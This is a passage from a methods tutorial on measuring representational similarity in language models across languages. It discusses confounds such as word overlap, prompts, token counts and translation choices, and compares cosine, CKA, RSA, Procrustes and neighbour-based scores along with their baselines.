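In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, later layers passed more often, but errors occurred at every depth and were most common around the middle of the network. Averaging over tokens generally worked better than using the final token. Two models trained to produce sentence vectors were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but they still struggled when it changed only a colour, a size or a spatial relation.

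Rizwan and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify each token from its vector. The classifiers did worst in the middle layers, where word overlap distorted the similarity scores most. A layer can therefore group sentences by their shared words even when it is hard to identify those words from its vectors.

The mid-network failures seem to contradict Acevedo and colleagues, who found paraphrases most similar in the central layers, but the two tests differ in difficulty. A paraphrase can be much closer to the original than unrelated sentences are, yet further away than a near-copy with one word changed. The models also differ. In Gemma3-12B, Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrase similarity peaked earlier and then dipped, which may be the same weakness that Rizwan and colleagues found in the Gemma 3 family.

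Neither study tested word overlap across languages, but translations also share words. English and French texts often share names, numbers and related words, which can produce identical tokens. English and Chinese texts share far fewer. If French scores as more similar to English than Chinese does, shared spelling may be part of the reason.

A researcher can test this with near-miss translations. For the river sentence, one would be "La rivière a débordé en janvier" ("The river flooded in January"). If the English sentence is no closer to its real translation than to this one, the score reflects the topic and shared words but not what happened to the river.

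### Instructions around the text

Many experiments put an instruction before the text, and its wording may vary between datasets or languages. To measure how much this matters, *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* gave three language models and three models that also process images the same inputs under two different prompts. The paper compares the activations at the last input token using

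$$\frac{\|X^B-X^A\|^2}{\|X^A\|^2}$$

where each row of $X^A$ is the activation for one input under the first prompt, and $X^B$ contains the activations under the second. For pairs of open questions, such as what topic a text is about and what emotion it expresses, this ratio was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers and rose to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. Because these are squared distances, the activations moved by about 1% to 10% of their typical length at first and by about 30% to 100% at the end.

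The early change may be small because each model's inputs ended in the same template, whichever prompt they contained, and the lowest layers mostly reflect the final token's identity. The change could be larger at a token inside the text or with inputs that end differently, so early layers aren't necessarily safe to compare under different instructions.

The amount of change also depended on the prompts. It was largest when one prompt was irrelevant to the text, such as a question about the capital of France. It was smallest between two yes/no questions about the same attribute, such as whether a text expresses joy and whether it expresses sadness.

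The largest part of the change was a single vector added to every text's activation. Subtracting each prompt's average activation removes this part, and scores based on distances between texts ignore it. But the prompts also changed the texts' positions relative to one another, particularly in the top layers. For example, a question about emotion brought texts with the same emotion closer together. Subtracting an average can't undo that, so it isn't a substitute for using the same instruction.

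In the paper itself, the Llama and Qwen models received chat templates, while OPT-2.7B, a base model, received a plain layout ending in "Answer:". The paper reports that a constant shift explains less of the early change in OPT and suggests that the models encode instructions differently. The different layouts could also explain some of this difference. Running all the models with the plain layout would help separate the two explanations.

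Averages over tokens seem less sensitive to instructions than final tokens. Rizwan and colleagues repeated one of their word-overlap tests on a Gemma chat model with three instructions and with none. They compared the resulting curves of success rate by layer using distance correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for independence. The correlation was 0.993 for averages and 0.78 for the final token, where the curves differed mostly in the second half of the network. Because these figures compare success rates, the activations themselves may have changed more.

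When the inputs are in several languages, no choice of instruction language is neutral. An English instruction adds English to every input, while a translated one changes the wording along with the language. Running both versions shows whether the result depends on this choice.

### Different numbers of tokens

Token counts can differ between languages by more than the earlier figures suggest. *The African Language Tax* (2026) cites Petrov and colleagues for a ratio of up to about fifteen. A tokeniser learns its vocabulary from a collection of text, so it usually splits languages that are rare in that collection into more, shorter pieces.

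*Fertility*, the number of tokens per word, is hard to separate from the amount of training data. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject it tested, but it notes that languages with high fertility also tend to have little training data. Either factor could lower accuracy, and either could also lower a similarity score.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the effects of fertility and the amount of training data. Using activations averaged over tokens, it found a direction associated with the model's assistant persona in each language and computed its cosine similarity with the English direction. The correlation between fertility and this similarity was −0.875. In a regression that also included each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages,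 both factors were significant, with coefficients of −0.429 for fertility and 0.485 for web share. Fertility therefore seems to matter beyond the amount of data, although a language's share of Common Crawl is only a rough guide to what a given model was trained on.

Token counts can also affect an average for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose every token's vector has a component of length 1 that is the same in all text, and a component of length 3 that is perpendicular to every other token's. In an average over $T$ tokens, the common component keeps its length while the rest shrinks to $3/\sqrt{T}$. The cosine between two unrelated texts of $T_1$ and $T_2$ tokens is then

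$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+9/T_1)(1+9/T_2)}}$$

A six-token English text scores 0.40 against an unrelated text of six tokens and 0.54 against one of 24 tokens. More tokens raise the score here, whereas in the persona study they were associated with lower similarity. The paper's suggested explanation is that many of the extra tokens are fragments that carry little meaning. The bias can therefore be in either direction, and a researcher can't correct for it without measuring it.

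Comparing token by token doesn't work when two languages split a sentence differently, because the tokens have no clear partners. *DEPART* (2026), which studies gaps between languages in multilingual models, rejects the method for this reason. It instead averages over tokens, computes CKA at the middle layer, and includes fertility as a separate variable in its analysis. Acevedo and colleagues used a fixed number of tokens from the end of each text. This gives each text the same number of tokens, but the last six may cover most of an English sentence and only two words of its translation.

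Tokens per word is also undefined for languages such as Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. With parallel texts, a researcher can instead divide each language's token count by the English count. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) likewise compares six tokenisers on parallel text, so that differences in content don't affect the counts.

### Different texts and translators

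Parallel texts hold the subject matter constant, but the translations may differ in how they were produced. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) translated sentences using Gemini and ChatGPT for Spanish, German and Italian, ChatGPT alone for Turkish and Arabic, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for Chinese. They asked for faithful translations in most languages, but told DeepSeek that the Chinese could be less faithful if that made it sound more natural. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also a later version of the model whose activations they measured.

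These choices are reasonable for their main purpose, which was averaging over six languages. They would be a problem for ranking the languages by similarity to English, because the translator and the instructions vary with the language. Native or advanced speakers checked at least 50 random sentences per language, and the researchers revised the process until every sentence in the sample was acceptable.

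Without parallel texts, the differences can be impossible to separate. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) studied Yami, an endangered Austronesian language from an island off Taiwan. They recorded how often each MLP neuron fired on text in each language, computed the cosine between two languages' firing rates at every layer, and averaged the results. In all nine models they tested, the three languages closest to Yami, out of eleven compared, were Austronesian. In Qwen3-4B, Yami had a cosine of 0.890 with Cebuano and 0.755 with English. The models appeared to group languages by family.

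Further comparisons weakened this interpretation. When the researchers added five non-Austronesian languages with little text online, three of them (Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa) were about as close to Yami as the Austronesian languages were. Indonesian, an Austronesian language with plenty of text online, grouped with the other well-resourced languages. Across sixteen languages, distance from Yami correlated at 0.879 with the logarithm of web corpus size. Any additional effect of language family was too uncertain to establish.

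The texts also differed. The Yami corpus had about 335,000 tokens from sources such as Bible translations, a dictionary and teaching materials, and nearly half of its entries were at most two words long. The other languages had web text, up to 100 million tokens each. Hsieh and Lian state that corpus composition and language identity "are not separated for Yami". Some of the distance between Yami and English may therefore come from differences between these types of text.

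That alone wouldn't explain why Cebuano is closer to Yami than English is, since the Cebuano and English profiles both came from web text. But if web collections for smaller languages contain proportionally more religious material, they would resemble the Yami corpus for reasons unrelated to grammar or language family. The published comparison can't rule this out.

### A procedure for matching the inputs

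To compare languages, it is best to start with parallel texts that were all translated under the same instructions. Speakers of each language should check a random sample. It also helps to get a second, independent translation of a few hundred sentences. If two French versions of the same sentences differ by 0.04 in their similarity to English, then a gap of 0.03 between French and Spanish could be due to translation choices alone.

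The same code should add the template, the instruction and the ending to every text. Before running the model, the researcher should print the full token sequence, including special markers, for several inputs from each language. This catches a missing template, or a start marker that appears twice because both the template and the tokeniser added one.

Parallel texts cover the same topics but differ in token count. Dropping sentences until the counts agree can leave a sample with unusually many names and numbers. It is safer to keep every sentence, group the sentences by the ratio of their token counts, and compare languages within each group. Sentences can also be grouped by how many tokens the two translations share.

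Where matching isn't possible, a crossed design can separate the factors. Suppose a researcher has English news and French novels. Adding French news and English novels allows these comparisons:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| English news and French news | Language |
| English novels and French novels | Language |
| English news and English novels | Genre |
| French news and French novels | Genre |
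| English news and French novels | Both |

If English news is as far from English novels as it is from French novels, genre alone could account for the original result. The effect of language should also be reported separately for each genre, because averaging a gap of 0.05 in news with one of 0.20 in novels would hide that the effect depends on genre.

Matched corpora aren't always available. There may never be enough Yami web text to match the other languages, but the Yami corpus comes with a Mandarin translation. Computing Mandarin's firing rates once from that translation and once from web text would show how much the choice of corpus changes the rates within one language. If the two Mandarin profiles differed as much as the Yami and English profiles do, the Yami result would be weak evidence about language families.

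## Choosing a similarity score

Matched inputs and one vector per text give the two matrices described earlier, $A$ for the English sentences and $B$ for their French translations. These matrices can score near 1 on one formula and near 0 on another, because a difference between them may affect one score but not the other. The table shows how each score responds when every row of one matrix is changed in the same way and the other matrix is left unchanged. A shift adds the same vector to every row.

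| Score | One set rotates | One set is rescaled | One set shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same |
| Representational similarity analysis (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | Same | Same | Same |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Neighbourhood overlap (cosine distances) | Same | Same | Changes |
| Information Imbalance (Euclidean distances) | Same | Same | Same |

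Cosine multiplies matching coordinates, so it needs vectors that share axes. The other scores don't need shared axes, because they compare texts within each set or fit a rotation first. But they do need paired inputs, so row 7 of $A$ must correspond to row 7 of $B$, and reordering the rows of one matrix changes the result. English news and French novels have no such pairs, so a CKA score between them is meaningless.

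A score that ignores rotation can also hide a real difference. If the French vectors are a rotated copy of the English ones, CKA is 1. But the next layer applies the same weights to both languages, so its outputs for the two will generally differ.

### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{u_jv_j}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

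Cosine similarity ignores the length of each vector, but it is affected by any component that all the vectors share. Suppose the vectors for two unrelated texts share a component of length 10, and each also has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the shared component and to the other text's own component. Their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. Without the shared component it is 0. A perfect translation pair, with identical text-specific components, scores 1.00, only 0.01 higher than the unrelated pair.

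This is anisotropy, usually measured as the average cosine between randomly chosen texts. Each coordinate $j$ contributes one term to the sum on the right of the formula, so the terms show where the anisotropy comes from. If the terms are all about equal, the whole space is tilted in one direction. If one term is much larger than the rest, that coordinate produces most of the similarity.

### Outlier dimensions

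The second case is common. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine this way in four small models: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the 11th layer of XLNet, two random tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and one coordinate out of 768 accounted for 99.6% of it. They called such coordinates "rogue dimensions". The very large first-token activations described earlier are a more extreme form of this.

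A coordinate can distort cosines in two ways. If it has the same large value in every text, it pushes all the scores towards 1 but barely changes their order. If its value varies a lot between texts, it also determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for the second problem by deleting the most influential coordinate and recomputing the cosines. In BERT's 11th layer, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

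These coordinates mattered far less to the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted words. Their values changed strongly at full stops, at the first position in the text, or at both, so a raw cosine can largely measure punctuation and position.

The remedy that worked best was *standardising*, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean over many texts and dividing by its standard deviation. It brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, but not in BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates varied widely. Earlier studies had found that the last layers of such models agreed poorly with human ratings, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that late layers did about as well as middle ones after standardising.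 A drop at the end of a raw-cosine profile may therefore be an artefact of a few coordinates.

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, studied the same problem across languages. In the eighth layer of XLM-R, an encoder trained on many languages, pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.92, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of it. They used cosines to find the English translations of 1,000 sentences in each of 36 languages. Accuracy was 50.4% with the raw vectors, 53.0% with coordinate 588 set to zero, and 60.1% with 18 large coordinates set to zero.

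*Whitening* raised it to 70.0%. Whitening centres the vectors and transforms them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. But a related model trained on parallel sentences scored 85.2% without any such treatment. Anisotropy had obscured part of the match between languages, and much of the remaining gap seems to be real misalignment.

Another of their results is more worrying for comparing languages. In the final layer of multilingual BERT, the average cosine between random sentences was 0.49 in English and 0.69 in Swahili, and it tended to be higher for languages with less training data. A raw cosine of 0.7 would therefore be well above the average for random sentences in English but ordinary in Swahili.

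*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, June 2026) compared 19 similarity formulas on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs, mostly English, checking each formula's scores against human labels. The best predictor of whether another formula would beat cosine was the share of the total variance held by the coordinate that varies most. In the ten models where this share was below 0.01, no alternative improved on cosine by a useful amount. In the other nine, mostly plain language models, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average, from a cosine baseline of 0.324.

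One formula, which ranks the coordinates within each vector and correlates the ranks, achieved nearly all of that gain. With ranks, a coordinate of 2,000 counts only as the highest rank. Model size didn't explain how much a model gained, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 while an embedding model of the same size gained 0.004.

To test whether the concentrated variance was responsible, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. On the nine affected models, cosine's correlation with the labels rose to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. Removing the top directions by default is a mistake, because on the other ten models they carried useful information and removing them made cosine slightly worse.

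Hämmerl and colleagues (2023) found multilingual BERT fairly anisotropic, while Parupudi (2026) classed it as well spread. Both may be right, because the first study measured average cosine and the second measured variance. Large coordinates that vary little raise the average cosine but hold little of the variance, so both numbers are worth computing.

Parupudi didn't test cross-lingual matching, so the 0.01 threshold is only a rough guide for translations. Like max pooling, ranking and standardising depend on the model's axes, but mean subtraction and whitening do not.

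### Centring each language separately

Subtracting a mean raises the question of which mean to subtract. Take the earlier example and add a language component of length 3 to every vector. It is the same for all English texts, and another one, perpendicular to it, is the same for all French texts. Suppose also that there are many texts and that their text-specific parts average out to zero. The choice of mean then changes everything:

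| Mean subtracted | Cosine of translations | Cosine of unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| One mean over both languages | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Each language's own mean | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The negative values in the middle row come from the method. When the two sets are the same size, their joint mean lies halfway between the two languages' means, so subtracting it leaves language components that point in exactly opposite directions.

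Centring each language on its own mean is a common choice and gives the clearest separation. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) justifies it by assuming that a sentence vector is the sum of a language part, similar for all sentences in that language, and a part that carries the meaning. The language part is unwanted in a search system that should find relevant documents in any language, and *SHIFT* (2026) uses centring as a baseline for such a system, alongside a method that removes each language's dominant directions.

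If the question is whether a model represents English and French in the same region of its activation space, the distance between the two languages' means is the answer, and centring each language on its own mean removes it. This can drastically change a layer profile. Suppose the languages start far apart, approach each other in the middle layers and separate again, while the arrangement of the sentences within each language never changes. The distance between the means tracks this movement, but the centred cosine stays constant across layers.

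The offset can also be an artefact. If every English text ends in a full stop and every Chinese one in 。, the difference between the two marks becomes part of the difference between the means. A chat template applied to only one language has the same effect. Centring removes these constant effects along with any real offset, and you can't tell from the centred score which it removed. This is a good reason to match the inputs first and treat centring as an additional analysis.

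Subtracting a language's mean removes only the offset that is constant across inputs in that language. If French questions are further from English questions than French statements are from English statements, subtracting a single French mean leaves part of the offset in both groups.

It is safest to report the distance between the two means, relative to the typical distance of a text from its own mean, along with cosines before and after centring. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) does something close to this. For each language, it lists the cosines of matching and non-matching items, and how often the nearest item in the other language is the correct match, before and after subtracting the language means.

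### CKA, representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance

To compute linear CKA, the researcher subtracts each matrix's own mean row and forms two $N\times N$ tables of inner products, $K=AA^{\top}$ and $L=BB^{\top}$. Entry $K_{ij}$ is large when English sentences $i$ and $j$ lie far from the mean in the same direction. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

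It runs from 0 to 1. Because the first step centres each language separately, CKA can never show that two languages occupy different regions.

CKA's main weakness is that directions with large variance dominate the tables. Suppose each set contains 100 uncorrelated features, and the two sets share only one. If the shared feature is ten times as large as the others in both sets, CKA is 0.99. In translated data, that feature could be whether a text ends in a question mark. CKA can also be too low. If both sets contain the same 100 features, all equal in size except for one that is enormous in the second set, CKA falls to about 0.1 even though no information is missing. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can compute the same function, with representations that map linearly onto each other, while their CKA approaches zero.

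"CKA" also refers to several formulas. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that these variants give different results on the same data. They differ in how they compare two texts, how they estimate the result from a sample, and whether they report a cosine or an angle. A cosine of 0.90 is an angle of 0.45 radians, which a reader could mistake for weak similarity. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues stresses the debiased estimate, particularly when there are fewer texts than dimensions.

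*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts from tables of distances. Let $D^A_{ij}$ be the distance between English sentences $i$ and $j$, and $D^B_{ij}$ the distance between their translations. RSA lists the entries for all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs and correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B)=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{D^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\,\{D^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

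The effect of rotating, scaling or shifting the representations on an RSA score depends on the distance used. With Euclidean distances, none of the three changes the score. With cosine distances, a shift can change it, so anisotropy can affect the result. The original version of RSA correlated the coordinates of two vectors. Rotation can change that score because it changes the average of a vector's coordinates. *The Confidence Score* (2026) points out that RSA becomes CKA if researchers centre the tables and compare them by cosine.

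Ranking the distances keeps a few huge ones from dominating RSA, but the score still mostly reflects texts that are far apart. A set of 2,000 sentences has 1,999,000 pairs, and at most 20,000 of them (about 1%) join a sentence to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Scrambling every sentence's close neighbours could therefore leave the score almost unchanged.

*Procrustes distance* asks how close the two sets come after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$:

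$$d(A,B)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\|AQ-B\|_F$$

Here the norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The raw distance has no upper limit and depends on how large the activations are, so a value of 40 is hard to interpret by itself. If both sets are centred and scaled to have norm 1, the distance ranges from 0 to about 1.41. Researchers can also apply the best $Q$, compute the ordinary cosine for each sentence, and average the results. The individual cosines show which sentences match badly. With fewer texts than dimensions, $Q$ is flexible enough to bring even unrelated sets close together, so it is better to fit $Q$ on some texts and test it on others.

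### Scores based on nearest neighbours

*Neighbourhood overlap* uses only the closest texts. For sentence $i$, let $\mathcal N_k^A(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in $A$, and $\mathcal N_k^B(i)$ its neighbours in $B$. The score is the average share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal N_k^A(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) uses this score with $k=10$ on the final-token activations of 24 models for 2,048 web texts. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, an overlap of 0.7. Some papers instead divide by the number of distinct texts in the two lists, here 13, which gives 0.54.

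A high overlap need not reflect meaning, because neighbour scores are also subject to the effects of text endings described earlier. Many of the neighbours in that example ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. When Wolfram and Schein fed the models random strings, early and late layers of different models still agreed well, because they grouped strings by their last few characters. For example, all strings ending in "Uc" were neighbours.

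The cut-off at $k$ also makes the score harsh. A text that is tenth on one list and eleventh on the other counts as a complete miss. The *Information Imbalance* avoids this by using ranks. For each sentence $i$, take its single nearest neighbour in $A$, call it $j^*(i)$, and find that text's rank $r^B_{i,j^*(i)}$ among the neighbours of $i$ in $B$:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r^B_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

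A lower value means greater similarity. The value is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in $A$ are also nearest neighbours in $B$, and about 1 if neighbours in $A$ don't help predict neighbours in $B$.

Swapping $A$ and $B$ can change the imbalance. Suppose the first set is thousands of numbers drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and the second is their squares. Numbers that are close together have close squares, so the imbalance from the numbers to the squares is almost 0. In the other direction it is about 0.67, because squaring loses the sign. About half the time, the nearest square belongs to a number of the opposite sign, such as −0.8 for 0.8, which is usually far away in the first set. The squares therefore predict the numbers less well than the reverse.

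Acevedo and colleagues used this property to compare DeepSeek-V3's representations of different languages. In the middle layers, the representations of English and the other language in each pair predicted each other equally well. In the late layers, English predicted five other languages better than they predicted English. The very first layers showed a small difference in the opposite direction, which they suspect is an effect of tokenisation.

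Noise can produce the same asymmetry, so it doesn't establish that English vectors contain more meaning. In a simulation where one set of vectors was a noisy transformation of the other, the original set predicted the noisy one better than the reverse. Asymmetry also appeared between layers given identical English sentences, with late layers predicting early ones better than the reverse. An asymmetry between languages is therefore easiest to interpret when both sets of vectors come from the same layer.

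### When the scores disagree

Acevedo and colleagues also computed CKA and neighbourhood overlap on the same English and Italian activations. All three scores showed the most similarity in the central layers, which is good evidence that the peak is real. But neighbourhood overlap peaked at only about 0.1 for the last token, 0.4 for an average of the last 20 tokens and 0.2 for those tokens joined end to end, while CKA was much higher in each case.

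The scores also differed for the joined tokens in the first layers, where CKA was very high and the other two were low. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that CKA was high there because the joined vectors have so many dimensions (143,360). In a simulation that supports this explanation, they drew 2,500 random vectors with 100,000 coordinates each, kept only a fraction of the coordinates, and compared the shortened vectors with the full ones. CKA was already near 1 when the fraction was small, while RSA and the neighbour scores continued to rise as the fraction grew.

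*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such disagreements. Suppose the distances from one text to three others are 1, 2 and 3 in one set, and 1, 4 and 9 in the other. The neighbours are the same, so the overlap is perfect, but the stretching lowers CKA. Random noise a tenth as large as the overall spread of the distances lowers CKA by only about 0.005, but it can reorder many close neighbours. A high CKA with a low overlap therefore suggests that the two sets match in their broad arrangement but not in detail.

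The choice of score affects the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recalculated the evidence after correcting for the scores that unrelated representations of the same width would get, and for picking the best of many layers. The trend towards global similarity largely disappeared, but models still agreed about which inputs were close neighbours. This is the best argument for preferring neighbour scores to CKA when comparing models. *From Plato to Aristotle* cautions that the contrast may depend partly on how the correction handles the choice of layers.

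Scores with the same invariances can still disagree. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared the last-layer representations of the final token in 11 models with about 7 billion parameters each, using four scores that all ignored rotation and scale. On a set of commonsense questions, the scores' rankings of model pairs had an average correlation of only 0.35. Falcon looked unusual by Procrustes distance and by a neighbour score, but not by the other two. On programming tasks, the average correlation was 0.65.

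Another way to judge a score is to check whether models it rates as different also behave differently. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity scores, does this and finds that the results vary with the dataset. For the small language model SmolLM2, CKA's correlation with differences in output probabilities was 0.52 on a sentiment dataset and 0.08 on a dataset of logical relations between sentences. On the second dataset, a score based on canonical correlation, which looks for the best-correlated combinations of coordinates, had a correlation of 0.53 with those differences.

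No score is best in every case, and computing six and reporting the most striking one would be misleading. It is better to choose a score that suits the question before seeing the profiles, and to add a second of a different kind as a check. If a peak appears in both CKA and neighbourhood overlap, its position is fairly secure, but its height is still uncertain because 0.4 on one scale has no fixed equivalent on the other.

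| Question | Score | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence's vector close to its translation's in the same model? | Cosine, for matched and shuffled pairs | Check whether one coordinate holds more than about 1% of the variance |
| Do two languages occupy the same region? | Distance between the language means, relative to the spread within each language | Match endings and templates first |
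| Do translations match apart from a constant language offset? | Cosine after centring each language | Report the size of the offset as well |
| Are the texts arranged alike overall in two languages, layers or models? | Linear CKA, or RSA with Euclidean distances | Repeat without the direction of largest variance |
| Could a rotation turn one set into the other? | Procrustes distance after centring and scaling | Fit the rotation on some texts and test it on others |
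| Do the same texts stay close together? | Neighbourhood overlap | State $k$ and the number of texts, and read some of the neighbours |
| Does one set predict the other better than the reverse? | Information Imbalance in both directions | Compare the same layer, and consider noise and tokenisation |

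## Setting baselines and testing for chance similarity

A CKA of 0.8 between English and French activations may be no higher than chance. With 1,000 texts and vectors of 4,096 dimensions, two sets of unrelated random vectors also have a CKA of about 0.8. An average cosine of 0.8 is also hard to interpret, because anisotropy can make the activations of unrelated texts point in similar directions. Every score therefore needs a baseline computed from mismatched pairs of texts.

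### Three baselines

One baseline keeps the texts and breaks the pairing. Let $s(A,B)$ be any similarity score, and let $\pi_kB$ be the French matrix with its rows in the $k$th of $K$ random orders. The gap between matched and shuffled pairs is

$$G_{\text{shuffled}}=s(A,B)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(A,\pi_kB)$$

A researcher can also bring in new texts. If $B'$ contains French sentences that translate none of the English ones, the gap between parallel and non-parallel sentences is

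$$G_{\text{non-parallel}}=s(A,B)-s(A,B')$$

If $B'$ is a random sample from the same corpus, the two gaps should be about the same. The second gap is more useful if the researcher chooses $B'$ to resemble $B$ in everything but meaning, which extends the grammar-matched control described earlier. For the river sentence, a good choice is "Le magasin a fermé en mars" ("The shop closed in March"), which has the same grammar and nearly the same length.

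The third baseline uses division. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, compare the similarity between languages with the similarity within one. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the vectors for sentence $i$ in English and French, their ratio is

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\cos(a_i,b_i)}{\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(b_i,b_j)}$$

A value above 1 means that a French sentence is, on average, closer to its English translation than to other French sentences.

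Components unrelated to meaning affect the three baselines differently. In the example below, every vector has a component of length 1 that encodes meaning. This component is identical for translations and perpendicular for unrelated sentences. As in the earlier example on centring, each vector also has a component shared by all texts and may have another shared by all texts in its language. The last column divides the gap by its largest possible value, 1 minus the shuffled score.

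| Common component | Language component | Matched cosine | Shuffled cosine | Gap | Ratio $R$ | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The gap ranges from 0.01 to 0.50 even though the meaning components match perfectly in every row. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the effect of anisotropy, because a large common component also shrinks the difference between matched and unrelated pairs. Rescaling the gap removes this shrinkage. The rescaled gap still falls when the languages have different offsets, which is useful for some questions and unwanted for others.

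Formatting confounds behave in the same way as these components:

| Confound | Matched minus shuffled | Parallel minus non-parallel | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ending or template in every text | Cancels, but shrinks the gap | Same, if $B'$ has it too | Pushes the ratio towards 1 |
| Ending or template that differs between languages | Cancels, but shrinks the gap | Same, if $B'$ matches $B$ | Survives and lowers the ratio |
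| Question marks, names, length or grammar that translations share | Survives | Cancels if $B'$ shares them too | Survives and raises the ratio |

Gao and colleagues' experiment shows how the last kind of confound can arise. They gave models an English passage and a question about it, asked either in English or in another language. Both inputs in a matched pair therefore contain the same English passage, while the inputs compared in the denominator contain different passages. A high ratio at the last input token could come partly from the shared passage. Comparing inputs that ask different questions about the same passage would show how much the passage contributes.

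### Separately trained models compared with shuffled pairs

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used shuffled pairs to test whether models trained on one language each arrive at similar representations. They took nine small models from the Goldfish family, which share an architecture but have separate vocabularies, weights and training texts. This gives 36 pairs of languages. For each pair, they computed linear CKA on translated sentences, then reordered the sentences of one language at random and computed it again. These are the last-layer averages on FLORES, a set of professionally translated sentences:

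| Pooling | Matched | Shuffled | Gap | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-weighted | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Word alignment | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

For word alignment, a program matched the words of each sentence to those of its translation, and each matrix row represented one word instead of one sentence. This method has the lowest baseline and the smallest gap, so a low shuffled score doesn't indicate strong similarity. The baseline is probably low because using words gives the matrices many more rows, and CKA's chance level falls as the number of rows grows.

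The matched score was higher than the shuffled one at every layer and for every pair of languages. To check that the shared architecture wasn't responsible, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups. Scores averaged 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

Two of their results with less common languages show why the baseline has to come from the same pair of models. At the middle layer, English scored 0.80 with Uzbek and 0.81 with Amharic, while the shuffled scores were 0.25 and 0.41. On the raw scores, the two languages look equally close to English. Subtracting the shuffled scores leaves gaps of 0.55 and about 0.40, which puts Amharic well behind. The rescaled gaps are both about 0.7, so that difference mostly disappears.

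Shuffling breaks the match in sentence form as well as in meaning, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they say that the gap isolates the correspondence in meaning between paired sentences. In their data, the best single predictor of a language pair's matched CKA was how different the two grammars are (rank correlation −0.64), as we would expect if sentence form contributes to the score. A gap of 0.6 is still too large to attribute to chance, but we don't know how much of it would remain against non-parallel sentences of the same form.

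### How small samples inflate CKA

The chance level of ordinary CKA can be very high because of the diagonals of its two tables of inner products. Suppose each set has $n$ random vectors with $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1. Each diagonal entry compares a text with itself and is about $d$. Each off-diagonal entry compares two different texts and has an average of 0 and a variance of $d$. When we multiply the tables entry by entry, the $n$ diagonal terms add up to about $nd^2$ and the rest cancel on average. The sum of squares within each table is about $nd^2+n^2d$. For two unrelated sets,

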